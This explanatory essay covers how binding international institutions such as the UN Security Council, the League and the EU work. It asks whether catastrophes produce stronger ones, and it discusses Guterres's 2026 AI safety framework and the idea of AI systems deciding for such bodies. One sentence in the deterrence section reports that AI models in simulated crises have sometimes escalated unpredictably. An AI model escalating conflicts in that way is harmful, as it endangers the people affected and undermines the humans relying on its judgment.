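# Binding global institutions after a catastrophe, and the risks of putting them under AI control

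## What binding international authority is, and how much of it exists

Binding international authority is the legal power of an international body to make decisions that states must obey, including states that voted against them. Few international bodies have much of it. Most advise, coordinate or collect information, and most treaties bind only the states that choose to join them. The best-known exception is the Security Council of the United Nations (UN), a committee of fifteen states that can order every UN member to stop trading with a country and authorise the use of force against it.

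The UN was founded in response to a catastrophe, which here means an event that kills or impoverishes people on a scale that existing states and institutions cannot manage. Governments negotiated its Charter in the last months of the Second World War, and the preamble opens with their resolve "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war". People who imagine the aftermath of another world war, a nuclear exchange or an environmental collapse often propose a stronger UN that can make states comply. Some now add that AI systems should help make its decisions, or make them outright. How much an AI system running such a body would control depends on the body's powers, and existing bodies have less power than many people suppose.

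### Advice, duty, enforcement and government

The UN's "power" can mean its ability to give advice, impose legal duties, enforce those duties, or govern in general. In practice, an institution can have some of these abilities without the others.

Most of what the General Assembly produces is advice. The Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, may discuss almost any subject and make recommendations under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter. A state that ignores a recommendation breaks no law. In 1997 the Assembly called for regional rotation and gender to be considered in choosing the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, and in 2015 it encouraged states to nominate women. Paolo Zampolli, an envoy of US President Donald Trump, dismissed such considerations in October 2026 as "political traditions" and not "legal rules", according to The National's *US envoy says next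 UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026). Zampolli was right about the law, because neither resolution is binding, but both carry weight in public opinion.

A binding decision creates a legal duty. When the Security Council decides on sanctions, a state that keeps trading breaches a treaty it has signed, even if nothing further happens to it. A decision can therefore be binding without enforcement, which is the practical means of making a state comply, such as inspection, sanctions or force. The political scientists Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that rules are still rules even if states sometimes break them, just as drivers sometimes break speed limits. The comparison is fair up to a point, but speed limits have police and courts behind them, which drivers cannot veto. International bodies seldom have an equivalent.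 *The International Authority Database*, a paper that introduces a dataset on what such organisations may do, records monitoring and enforcement among their more weakly developed functions.

A body whose remit covered only one subject would not be a government, even if it had binding powers and the means to enforce them. A world government is a single political authority with legislative, executive and judicial power over all states. A world federation is a world government whose constitution divides powers between the centre and the member states, much as in the United States or Germany. Global governance is the much looser arrangement that exists now, a mass of treaties, organisations and habits of cooperation with no government above the states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" covers any world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its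 own supremacy. That agency might be a government, a dominant state or an AI system.

### Pooling and delegation

States can give up control over a decision by pooling it or delegating it. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) complain in *Soft Pooling* that scholars often conflate the two. States pool a decision when they make it together by a vote in which any one of them can be outvoted. They delegate it when they give it to an agent, such as a secretariat, a court or an AI system, that acts on their behalf. The risk of pooling is that a state may lose a vote on something it cares about, while the risk of delegating is that the agent may pursue its own agenda.

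Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, scored pooling and delegation from 0 to 1 for seventy-six organisations between 1950 and 2010. For pooling, they score the voting rule among states: 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 for unanimity, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. They multiply this by a weight for how binding the result is (1 if fully, 0.75 if conditionally, 0.25 if not at all) and by another if national ratification must follow. A simple majority vote on a non-binding decision therefore scores 0.25, less than the 0.33 for a unanimous vote on a binding one. For delegation, they score how independent of governments the participants are when a body sets the agenda and takes the final decision, and how strong its courts or tribunals are.

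The two scales are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14 in 2010. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, decides by simple majority but gives its staff little beyond secretarial work. ECOWAS, the West African community, has a powerful secretariat and court, but each member can veto nearly any decision except those on peacekeeping.

States are most reluctant to delegate final decisions. The median score for this kind of delegation is zero, and Hooghe and colleagues found only two cases in sixty years of a secretariat making such decisions: the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, on its budget and some policies between 1952 and 1967, and the Commonwealth's secretariat, on members' unpaid dues since 2004. Their data stop in 2010, but an international body that let an AI system make final decisions would depart from a very consistent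 practice.

In their earlier study of seventy-two organisations, Hooghe and Marks found that bodies with many members tend to have more of both pooling and delegation. Bodies that cover a broad range of subjects delegate more but pool less, which they explain by governments' fear of being outvoted on something that matters at home. A strengthened UN would have nearly every state as a member and a very wide remit, so its size would tend to favour majority voting while its remit would tend to discourage it.

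The table places five bodies on the two scales and adds whom their decisions bind.

| Body | Pooling | Delegation | Whom its decisions bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Majority or two-thirds vote with no veto, but mostly over advice | Slight: government delegates vote | Members, on internal matters such as the budget; otherwise nobody |
| Security Council | Nine votes of fifteen, with a veto for five states | Slight: government delegates vote | All UN members |
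| International Court of Justice | None: states do not vote on judgments | High: fifteen independent judges | The states in the case, which must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | High on paper, since its treaty allows majority votes; members in practice seek consensus | High in disputes, which go to independent panels | The states in the dispute |
| European Union (EU) | High for most laws; unanimity on tax and most foreign policy | The highest that Hooghe and Marks measured | Member states, and often people and firms within them |

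The consequences of refusing to comply vary even more than the voting rules. A state that wins at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can ask the Security Council under Article 94 to give effect to the judgment. Nicaragua tried this in 1986, after the Court had ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels, and the United States vetoed the resolution. At the WTO, the winner may get permission to retaliate with tariffs, which helps large economies more than small ones. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

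The EU has gone furthest in binding its members. National judges apply EU law directly, even against their own governments, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine member states. When Poland did not pay the Court's 2021 fine of €1 million a day, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The EU has no army or police force to coerce members, so its authority depends on national courts following its law and on members wanting its funds.

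### The Charter's rules on obedience and force

The Security Council's authority rests on a few articles of the UN Charter. Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. This agreement makes those decisions binding even on states that are not on the Council. The Council has fifteen members at a time: five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

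Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs any nine votes. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Each of the five permanent members, the states most able to start a world war, can therefore veto the use of the Council's strongest powers against itself.

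The UN Security Council's enforcement powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 40, it may call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to keep the situation from worsening. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, or breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that these measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces under Article 42. It has no army of its own because the agreements to supply troops envisaged in Article 43 were never made, so it authorises willing states to act.

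Article 2(7) of the United Nations (1945) Charter denies the UN any authority "to intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Security Council itself judges when there is a threat to the peace, and a threat need not involve invasion. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was one. In practice, the need for nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members limits the Council far more than any legal protection for domestic affairs does.

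### A binding decision at work: North Korea, 2006

On October 9, 2006, North Korea announced its first nuclear test. Five days later, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The Council identified a clear threat to international peace and security, which met the condition in Article 39, and invoked Chapter VII and Article 41. It then *decided* that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and that all states must stop supplying it with heavy arms, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. It only *called upon* states to cooperate in inspecting cargo. Lawyers read these verbs closely because "decides," unlike "calls upon," normally creates a duty under Article 25.

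Each national government then had to turn the resolution into its own export controls and asset freezes, and to report to a committee of the Council's members. In 2009 the Council added a panel of experts to investigate evasion.

The legal duty was as clear as such duties get, but North Korea rejected it the same day and tested five more nuclear devices between 2009 and 2017. Smuggling continued through ports and companies that governments could not or would not police. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, the UN's main independent check on whether states obeyed the sanctions. Because the panel needed renewing, a single veto was enough to end it, and it closed at the end of April. States still had to obey the sanctions, which had no end date and could be lifted only by a new vote that any permanent member could block.

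### The United Nations in late 2026

The UN's finances show the same gap between duty and enforcement. The budget is one of the few matters on which the Assembly's decisions are binding. Under Article 17, the Assembly divides the costs among members, who must pay. The penalty for not paying, under Article 19, is that a state loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two full years' contributions. The state keeps any seat or veto it has in the Security Council.

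By the end of September 2026, 141 UN members had paid their regular dues in full. Members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, more than 90 percent of it owed by one state, and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The United States, which is assessed for 22 percent of the regular budget, still owed more than $4 billion across the two after paying $827 million that month.

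An accounting rule had made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to its members at the end of each budget period, even when it was unspent because members had never paid it in. In June the Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, which spared the UN from returning $420 million in January 2027. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair and warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless more dues came in.

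The United Nations has also cut staff. Its 2026 budget of $3.45 billion largely followed Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal to cut funding by 15 percent and staffing by nearly 19 percent, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. By October the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, and Guterres was proposing to cut another $40.8 million in 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

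Guterres leaves office on December 31, and as of early December he had no successor. Under Article 97, the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on November 30, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, received eleven votes in favour, two more than a candidate needs. Two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had only one permanent member against her, but her eight votes in favour were one too few.

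The Assembly has gone around a deadlock like this before, as Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* recalls. In 1950 the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, and the Assembly voted on its own to extend his term by three years. The Soviet government called the extension illegal and stopped dealing with Lie, who announced his resignation in 1952.

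## Whether catastrophes lead to stronger international institutions

The United Nations came out of a world war, as did the League of Nations, the body it replaced. Many people infer that another disaster on that scale would produce something stronger. Their argument has four premises:

1. A catastrophe discredits the order that failed to prevent it.
2. It shows states a danger that they share and cannot handle alone.
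3. It leaves some state or group of states able to found a new body.
4. It makes those founders willing to obey the new body themselves.

If all four premises hold, the survivors have the motive and the means to create an institution with binding authority. The premise about the founders' willingness is the hardest to satisfy, because a state strong enough to found such an institution can often do without it.

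### Wells and Wagar

H. G. Wells wrote the best-known literary account of a catastrophe leading to world government, *The World Set Free* (1914), just before the First World War. In the novel, a war in the 1950s destroys most of the world's great cities with what Wells called atomic bombs. The French ambassador in Washington persuades the surviving rulers to meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore, where they proclaim a world republic and take control of the material that powers the bombs. A young king, Egbert, gives up his crown without a struggle. Another, the king of the Balkans, pretends to join but hides bombs of his own, and dies after trying to destroy the council from the air.

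The plot of H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* depends on most rulers giving up power willingly, as King Egbert does, and few plotting to seize it, as the king of the Balkans does. Wells came to doubt this, admitting in a 1921 preface that rulers who would voluntarily remake the world had so far remained a dream.

W. Warren Wagar, a historian who had written extensively on Wells, told a similar story without relying on repentant rulers. *A Short History of the Future* (1989) is written as a history from some two centuries in the future. Giant corporations dominate the world until a nuclear war in 2044, after which a revolutionary World Party builds a socialist world state. The party replaces the old governments, so it doesn't need their consent, but this also means that whoever is best organised after the disaster decides what the new order is for. The world state eventually gives way to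 a multitude of small self-governing communities.

### The League: a discredited order and an unwilling founder

By the First World War armistice of November 11, 1918, many politicians blamed the war on secret alliances and arms races, and US President Woodrow Wilson had made a league of nations one of his war aims.

They disagreed about what should replace that order. At the Paris peace conference, the French delegate Léon Bourgeois proposed an international force with a permanent general staff, but Britain and the United States rejected it. The League's Covenant instead required members to take serious disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war. Members had to cut off trade with any state that broke these rules by going to war, but the Council could only recommend sending troops, and most decisions needed unanimity.

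The Covenant of the League of Nations took effect on January 10, 1920, fourteen months after the armistice. The United States never joined. Many senators objected to the duty to defend other members' territory, and Wilson told his supporters to reject a version with reservations that weakened that duty. In March 1920 the treaty fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. On paper, the Covenant's duty to impose sanctions was automatic. In 1921, however, the League's Assembly adopted resolutions that let each government judge for itself whether another state had broken the Covenant, which made sanctions largely a matter of national choice.

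### The UN: a founder with the means

The Allies planned the UN during the Second World War. In October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared that they would set up a general international organisation. Their officials drafted its main features at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. Fifty states negotiated the final text of the Charter in San Francisco from April to June 1945, and it took effect on October 24, less than eight weeks after Japan's surrender.

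The Soviet delegation at Dumbarton Oaks made the most ambitious military proposal, an international air force. The Americans and British preferred national units that governments would hold ready for the Security Council. The Council got its powers over sanctions and force, but governments never provided the units.

This time the United States had the means to act as founder. Its mainland had escaped the destruction, and its factories made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. It was also willing, up to a point, and the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Roosevelt and Truman had brought senators from both parties into the negotiations, and the veto let the United States block any Council order it opposed.

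The shared danger mattered less than the argument from catastrophe suggests. Delegates signed the UN Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so they designed it in response to the war they had just fought. Nuclear weapons then gave states a much stronger reason to submit to common control. But the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, failed as the wartime alliance broke up.

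The boldest transfer of authority after the war came later and on a smaller scale. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority, to make another war between them practically impossible. The European Coal and Steel Community started work in 1952, seven years after the fighting in Europe ended. It had six members and covered two industries, but its High Authority had the rare power to make some final decisions itself. France and its neighbours had recently been through a catastrophe, but they also had functioning governments, American protection and a specific problem to solve.

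### Chernobyl: a shared danger and a modest duty

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The delay showed that one country's secrecy about a nuclear accident can endanger people in other countries.

Governments responded quickly. That summer, their experts drafted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear material. States adopted both on September 26, five months after the explosion. The first took effect in October and requires a state to notify others at once of an accident whose radioactive release may harm them. The second took effect in February 1987. It sets out how states can ask for help and lets the states they ask decide what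 to offer.

Neither convention gives anyone the power to inspect or close an unsafe reactor, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remains voluntary. Proposals for binding international safety standards made slower progress, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety was not adopted until 1994. It relies on governments reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending it to require more safety upgrades at existing plants. In 2015 the parties settled for a declaration that was not legally binding.

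Governments were also able to act quickly in 1986 partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Governments had preferred to keep this advice optional, but Chernobyl led them to turn it into law.

### COVID-19: a shared danger and no agreement on who pays

The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and reached nearly every country, so it should be a favourable case for the argument that catastrophes lead to stronger international institutions. In May 2021 an independent panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, judged the existing system unfit for purpose. The panel's leaders, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Helen Clark of New Zealand, proposed a pandemic treaty and a Global Health Threats Council that could hold governments to account. They also wanted WHO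 to be able to investigate outbreaks at short notice and publish its findings without a government's permission.

WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. Under Article 22 (WHO, 2025), the agency's secretariat does not gain "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law or policy, or to order countries to ban travellers, vaccinate people or impose lockdowns. Opponents had campaigned against the agreement by claiming it would give WHO these powers.

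The other provisions are similarly cautious. The mechanism for encouraging compliance must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if the states involved agree in writing. A state may give notice of withdrawal after two years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later.

Under the agreement's most demanding provision, participating manufacturers would make available to WHO a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated. In return, states would rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. An annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing is meant to set out the details, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts that annex. The agreement then needs sixty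 ratifications to take effect.

Negotiators were due to present the annex in May 2026 but missed the deadline. All WHO members backed an extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex*. In the talks, developed countries want users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object because they would hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. A further round in September also ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. On November 13 the members reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to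 WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they succeed, governments will not be able to sign until about seven years after the emergency began.

COVID-19 showed that states can agree about a danger but disagree about who should bear the burden of responding to it. The pandemic also discredited both national and international institutions. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO, one of the UN's main agencies, citing its handling of the pandemic, and American negotiators stopped taking part in talks on a pandemic agreement. No other state took over the role of the United States, which had done the most to found the UN system.

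### Why victors sometimes accept limits

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers the best-known explanation of why a powerful founder might restrain itself. *After Victory* (2001) considers a state that has just won a major war and has more power than it can expect to keep. The state could dominate the losers and its own allies, withdraw, or strike a bargain in which it accepts some limits on its power and the weaker states accept its leadership.

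Both sides gain from this. The weaker states get rules, regular consultation and some protection against being bullied or abandoned. The victor needs less force to maintain the order, and can hope that the institutions will still serve its interests after its advantage shrinks. This works only if the weaker states believe the victor will keep its word. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better able to persuade them, because other governments can watch their debates, lobby their officials and see policy changes coming. He also expects a victor with a large lead to have more to offer and more reason to offer it.

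Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds the bargain most developed among the Western democracies after 1945. His evidence for that period comes mainly from the economic institutions and NATO, and less from the UN. The theory fits the contrast with 1919 quite well. Wilson offered restraint, but the European allies could not be sure the United States would stay, and it did not.

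Critics doubt that the institutions provided much of the restraint. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller argued that fear of the Soviet Union better explains Western cooperation. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, a central part of the post-war monetary system, without consulting the allies who depended on it. They complained but stayed in the alliance, which gives Schweller's argument some support.

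Ikenberry's bargain leaves the strongest state much freer than Wells's world republic would. It explains how a victor might consult others and follow rules most of the time, but it gives little reason to expect that a victor would let other states outvote it on questions of war. It also assumes that some state wins, and a nuclear exchange might leave no state with the resources to lead. A victor that was not a democracy would find it harder to convince other states that it would keep its promises of restraint.

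### What else catastrophes do

The argument that catastrophes lead to stronger international institutions relies heavily on 1919 and 1945, which people remember because large institutions followed. Other disasters led to much less institution-building. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 probably killed more people than the fighting of the First World War, but the health organisation that the League later created mainly collected information and gave advice. Anyone who counts only the disasters that led to new institutions will overestimate how often disasters have that effect.

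A catastrophe can also destroy the capacity that a new institution would need. Inspectors, courts and relief programmes depend on governments that can collect taxes and keep records. In 1945 much of Europe and Asia was in ruins, but the United States could still fund and organise new institutions. An environmental collapse that damaged every major economy would leave no country able to do this, and governments struggling to feed their own people would have little to spare for a common budget.

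When a war does leave states able to found an institution, they write the rules in their own favour. The League of Nations kept Germany out until 1926. The UN Charter still refers to "enemy states", the countries that fought against its signatories in the Second World War, although UN members agreed in 2005 that these references should be deleted. Such a body may keep the peace, but people in the defeated countries have reason to see it as the victors' instrument.

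Fear may also make people turn to their own state. In the first months of COVID-19, governments competed for masks and ventilators, and by April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted eighty countries and customs territories restricting exports of medical and other goods. A government that had promised its supplies to foreigners would have struggled to defend that promise at home. A disaster can therefore reduce public support for cooperation, at least while shortages last, even though it makes cooperation more valuable.

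Finally, the terms on which an institution is founded tend to last even after the founders' power changes, because the institution gives them the means to protect their original privileges. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have protected their veto in this way, and the promised review of it never took place. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that António Guterres, the UN's outgoing Secretary-General, has complained that global institutions still reflect the world of 1945. A catastrophe may provide a rare chance to create an institution, but its founders will be tired, frightened and in a hurry, and later generations may have to live with their mistakes.

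### Building before the disaster

The alternative is to build the institution before a catastrophe. Governments then have time to test a design, their administrations are intact, and nobody yet knows who the victors will be, which should make fair rules easier to accept. But it is hard to persuade governments to take on immediate burdens to prevent a danger that has not yet killed anyone, and states that are ahead in a technology have an obvious reason to delay any limit on it.

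Guterres has tried this approach with artificial intelligence. On November 23, 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year (quoted in Arab News). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that others can learn from them. States accepted a similar duty after Chernobyl, but Guterres is asking for this one before a comparable disaster.

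Concern about AI is widespread. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the proposal falls far short of binding authority. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, who said countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. The call to action from the hosts, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was a political appeal without firm funding, and there was no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

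The missing commitments matter because those two countries are the most likely founders of a stronger body. According to allAfrica, Guterres also told Mottley that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, a difficulty that the planners of 1945 did not face. He said the institutions created after the Second World War were "today not adequately equipped" for this. Mottley's own answer, which did not depend on a global body, was that her government should be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of buying them.

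A voluntary framework could still be useful later, much as the IAEA's guidelines were in 1986. If a serious accident did change governments' minds, they would have agreed definitions, trained inspectors and a text to amend while their attention lasted. It is uncertain whether they will have even a voluntary framework by November 2027. Guterres has said he will urge his successor to give the control of AI particular attention, Mediafax reported. Such talks can move slowly. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended to 2028 the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, which Guterres wants banned, Berliner Zeitung noted.

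## Bodies meant to prevent war

People have proposed international bodies that can use force mainly to prevent war. Their main argument comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a book about government within a single country. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he thought that people without a ruler would be at war, even if most of them wanted only to be left alone.

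Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. Anyone can therefore hope to take what a neighbour has, and everyone has reason to fear losing what they have. Waiting to find out which neighbours are dangerous may be fatal, so the safest course is to overpower them first, which Hobbes called "anticipation". People who only defend themselves will eventually lose to those who keep expanding. Hobbes also blamed greed and pride, but fear matters most to the argument because it can set even peaceful people against each other. His remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Once people expect it to stop attackers, they no longer need to strike first.

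Hobbes saw that kings were in much the same position as individuals without a government, and compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. But he did not conclude that kings needed a ruler above them. He argued that governments protect their subjects' work and trade, so rivalry between states does not cause the misery that lawlessness causes between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) points out that he also thought leagues of states could be useful while they lasted.

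The case for a world authority therefore also depends on the premise that states can no longer protect their people from one another's attacks. Nuclear weapons are the main support for this premise. A small country with a few warheads can destroy a large country's cities, which makes the two equal in Hobbes's sense. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that this technology had made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. More recently, Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, cited the war in Ukraine and the environmental crisis as reasons to think a world government could be better than the present system.

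### When punishment deters

A small model shows what a common power has to achieve. Suppose a government is considering an attack, or a secret weapons programme, that international rules forbid. Let G be what it expects to gain, S the cost of the punishment in the same units, and p the chance of being punished. The government breaks the rules if

G > p × S

If G is 10 and S is 50, the two sides balance when p is 10/50, or 0.2. The government obeys if the chance of punishment is higher than that. For a state that can veto its own punishment, p is near zero, so harsher penalties hardly help. At p = 0.01, S would have to exceed 1,000 to deter it.

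The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that other states detect the violation multiplied by the chance that they act once they know. If they have a 90 percent chance of detecting it but only a 10 percent chance of acting, p is 0.09, less than half the level required for deterrence. Detecting every violation would raise p only to 0.1.

Part of what a state gains from attacking can be safety from a neighbour it fears. Suppose 4 of the 10 units come from captured territory and 6 from removing a neighbour that might attack first. A body that reliably protected the state from that neighbour would eliminate those 6 units, and p would then need to exceed only 0.08. This is closer to Hobbes's idea, in which the common power reassures people as well as threatening them.

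The model has limits. Leaders misjudge the odds, or gamble because they expect to lose power at home anyway, and AI models in simulated crises have sometimes escalated in ways that are hard to predict. But the model is still useful for identifying which of these quantities a proposed institution would change.

### Collective security and the missing forces

Under collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. In *Revitalising UN Collective Security*, Johnstone (2024) contrasts this with collective defence, as in NATO, where members expect the attack to come from outside the group. Collective security requires members to agree on who the aggressor is, then impose enough trade sanctions or send enough troops to defeat it. A member that expects this response should never attack.

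The League of Nations had its clearest test in October 1935, when Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. The League found within days that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty states restricted trade with Italy. But they did not cut off its oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, because the British and French governments still hoped to have Mussolini on their side against Germany. Italian forces took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions in July.

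The UN Charter was meant to solve this by having states commit forces in advance. Under Article 43, all members undertook to make troops, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council on its call, including the right to cross their territory. Special agreements would set the details. Under Article 45, members were to keep air-force units ready for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff would help the Council plan operations.

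The Military Staff Committee (1947) sent the Council its report on these forces on April 30, 1947. The five members had agreed on 25 of its 41 articles, but not on how much each should contribute. The United States had considered supplying twenty divisions, or more than 300,000 troops, plus 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020, *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*). The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equally, which would have limited everyone to what the weakest could supply. It also wanted the troops to return to their own countries soon after each operation, to keep American forces from gaining foreign bases under the UN flag. The talks broke down that year.

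The Council has since depended on states that volunteer their forces. It recommended help for South Korea in 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and authorised an American-led coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990. When no capable state is willing to act, the Council can do little. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, it decided to enlarge its small mission there. No member vetoed the decision, but none of the nineteen governments that had undertaken to keep troops on standby for the UN agreed to send any. The genocide killed some 800,000 people in all.

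Forces supplied under Article 43 might have helped in Rwanda, but they could never have fought a permanent member. Johnstone explains that the Council's founders designed it to let the great powers use force together when they judged this necessary, not to restrain them. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General who tried to revive Article 43 in 1992, conceded that such forces might never be able to face a major modern army, but thought they would still be useful against weaker ones. Completing the Charter's design would therefore raise p for states without a powerful patron and leave it near zero for the five permanent members.

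### International ownership of the dangerous technology

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government expected others to build them within years. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, how to control the weapons. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of the ideas. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March.

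The main argument of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was that inspection alone would fail. A country enriches uranium for power stations and for bombs in much the same way, so inspectors who found a national plant would have to guess what the government intended. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that could make bomb material. Countries could still run small research reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine. Under this plan, a national enrichment plant would itself be evidence of a violation.

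The advisers also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries would have time to respond before the offender had built an arsenal.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the UN. Baruch kept international ownership and added a demand for swift punishment. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that no state should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. Under the plan, states would first set up the Authority and its controls, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

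Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and leave most questions of inspection until later. The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version:

- It would have to open its territory and give up its own atomic programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more.
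- Friends of the United States had a majority at the UN, and without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose votes on whether it had cheated.
- The Authority would have owned mines and plants inside a planned economy, and its inspectors would have travelled through a country that treated even ordinary maps as secret.
- Stalin wanted a bomb, and had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945.

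At the end of December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent to it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Acheson had thought Baruch's addition was a mistake. He believed that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were, so removing the veto gained nothing and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. Baruch replied that a law without a penalty was worthless. In the model's terms, international ownership would have made detection much more likely, and Baruch hoped that abolishing the veto would make action much more likely too. But a vote could not make other governments willing to fight the Soviet Union. Given Stalin's own atomic programme, the plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's addition.

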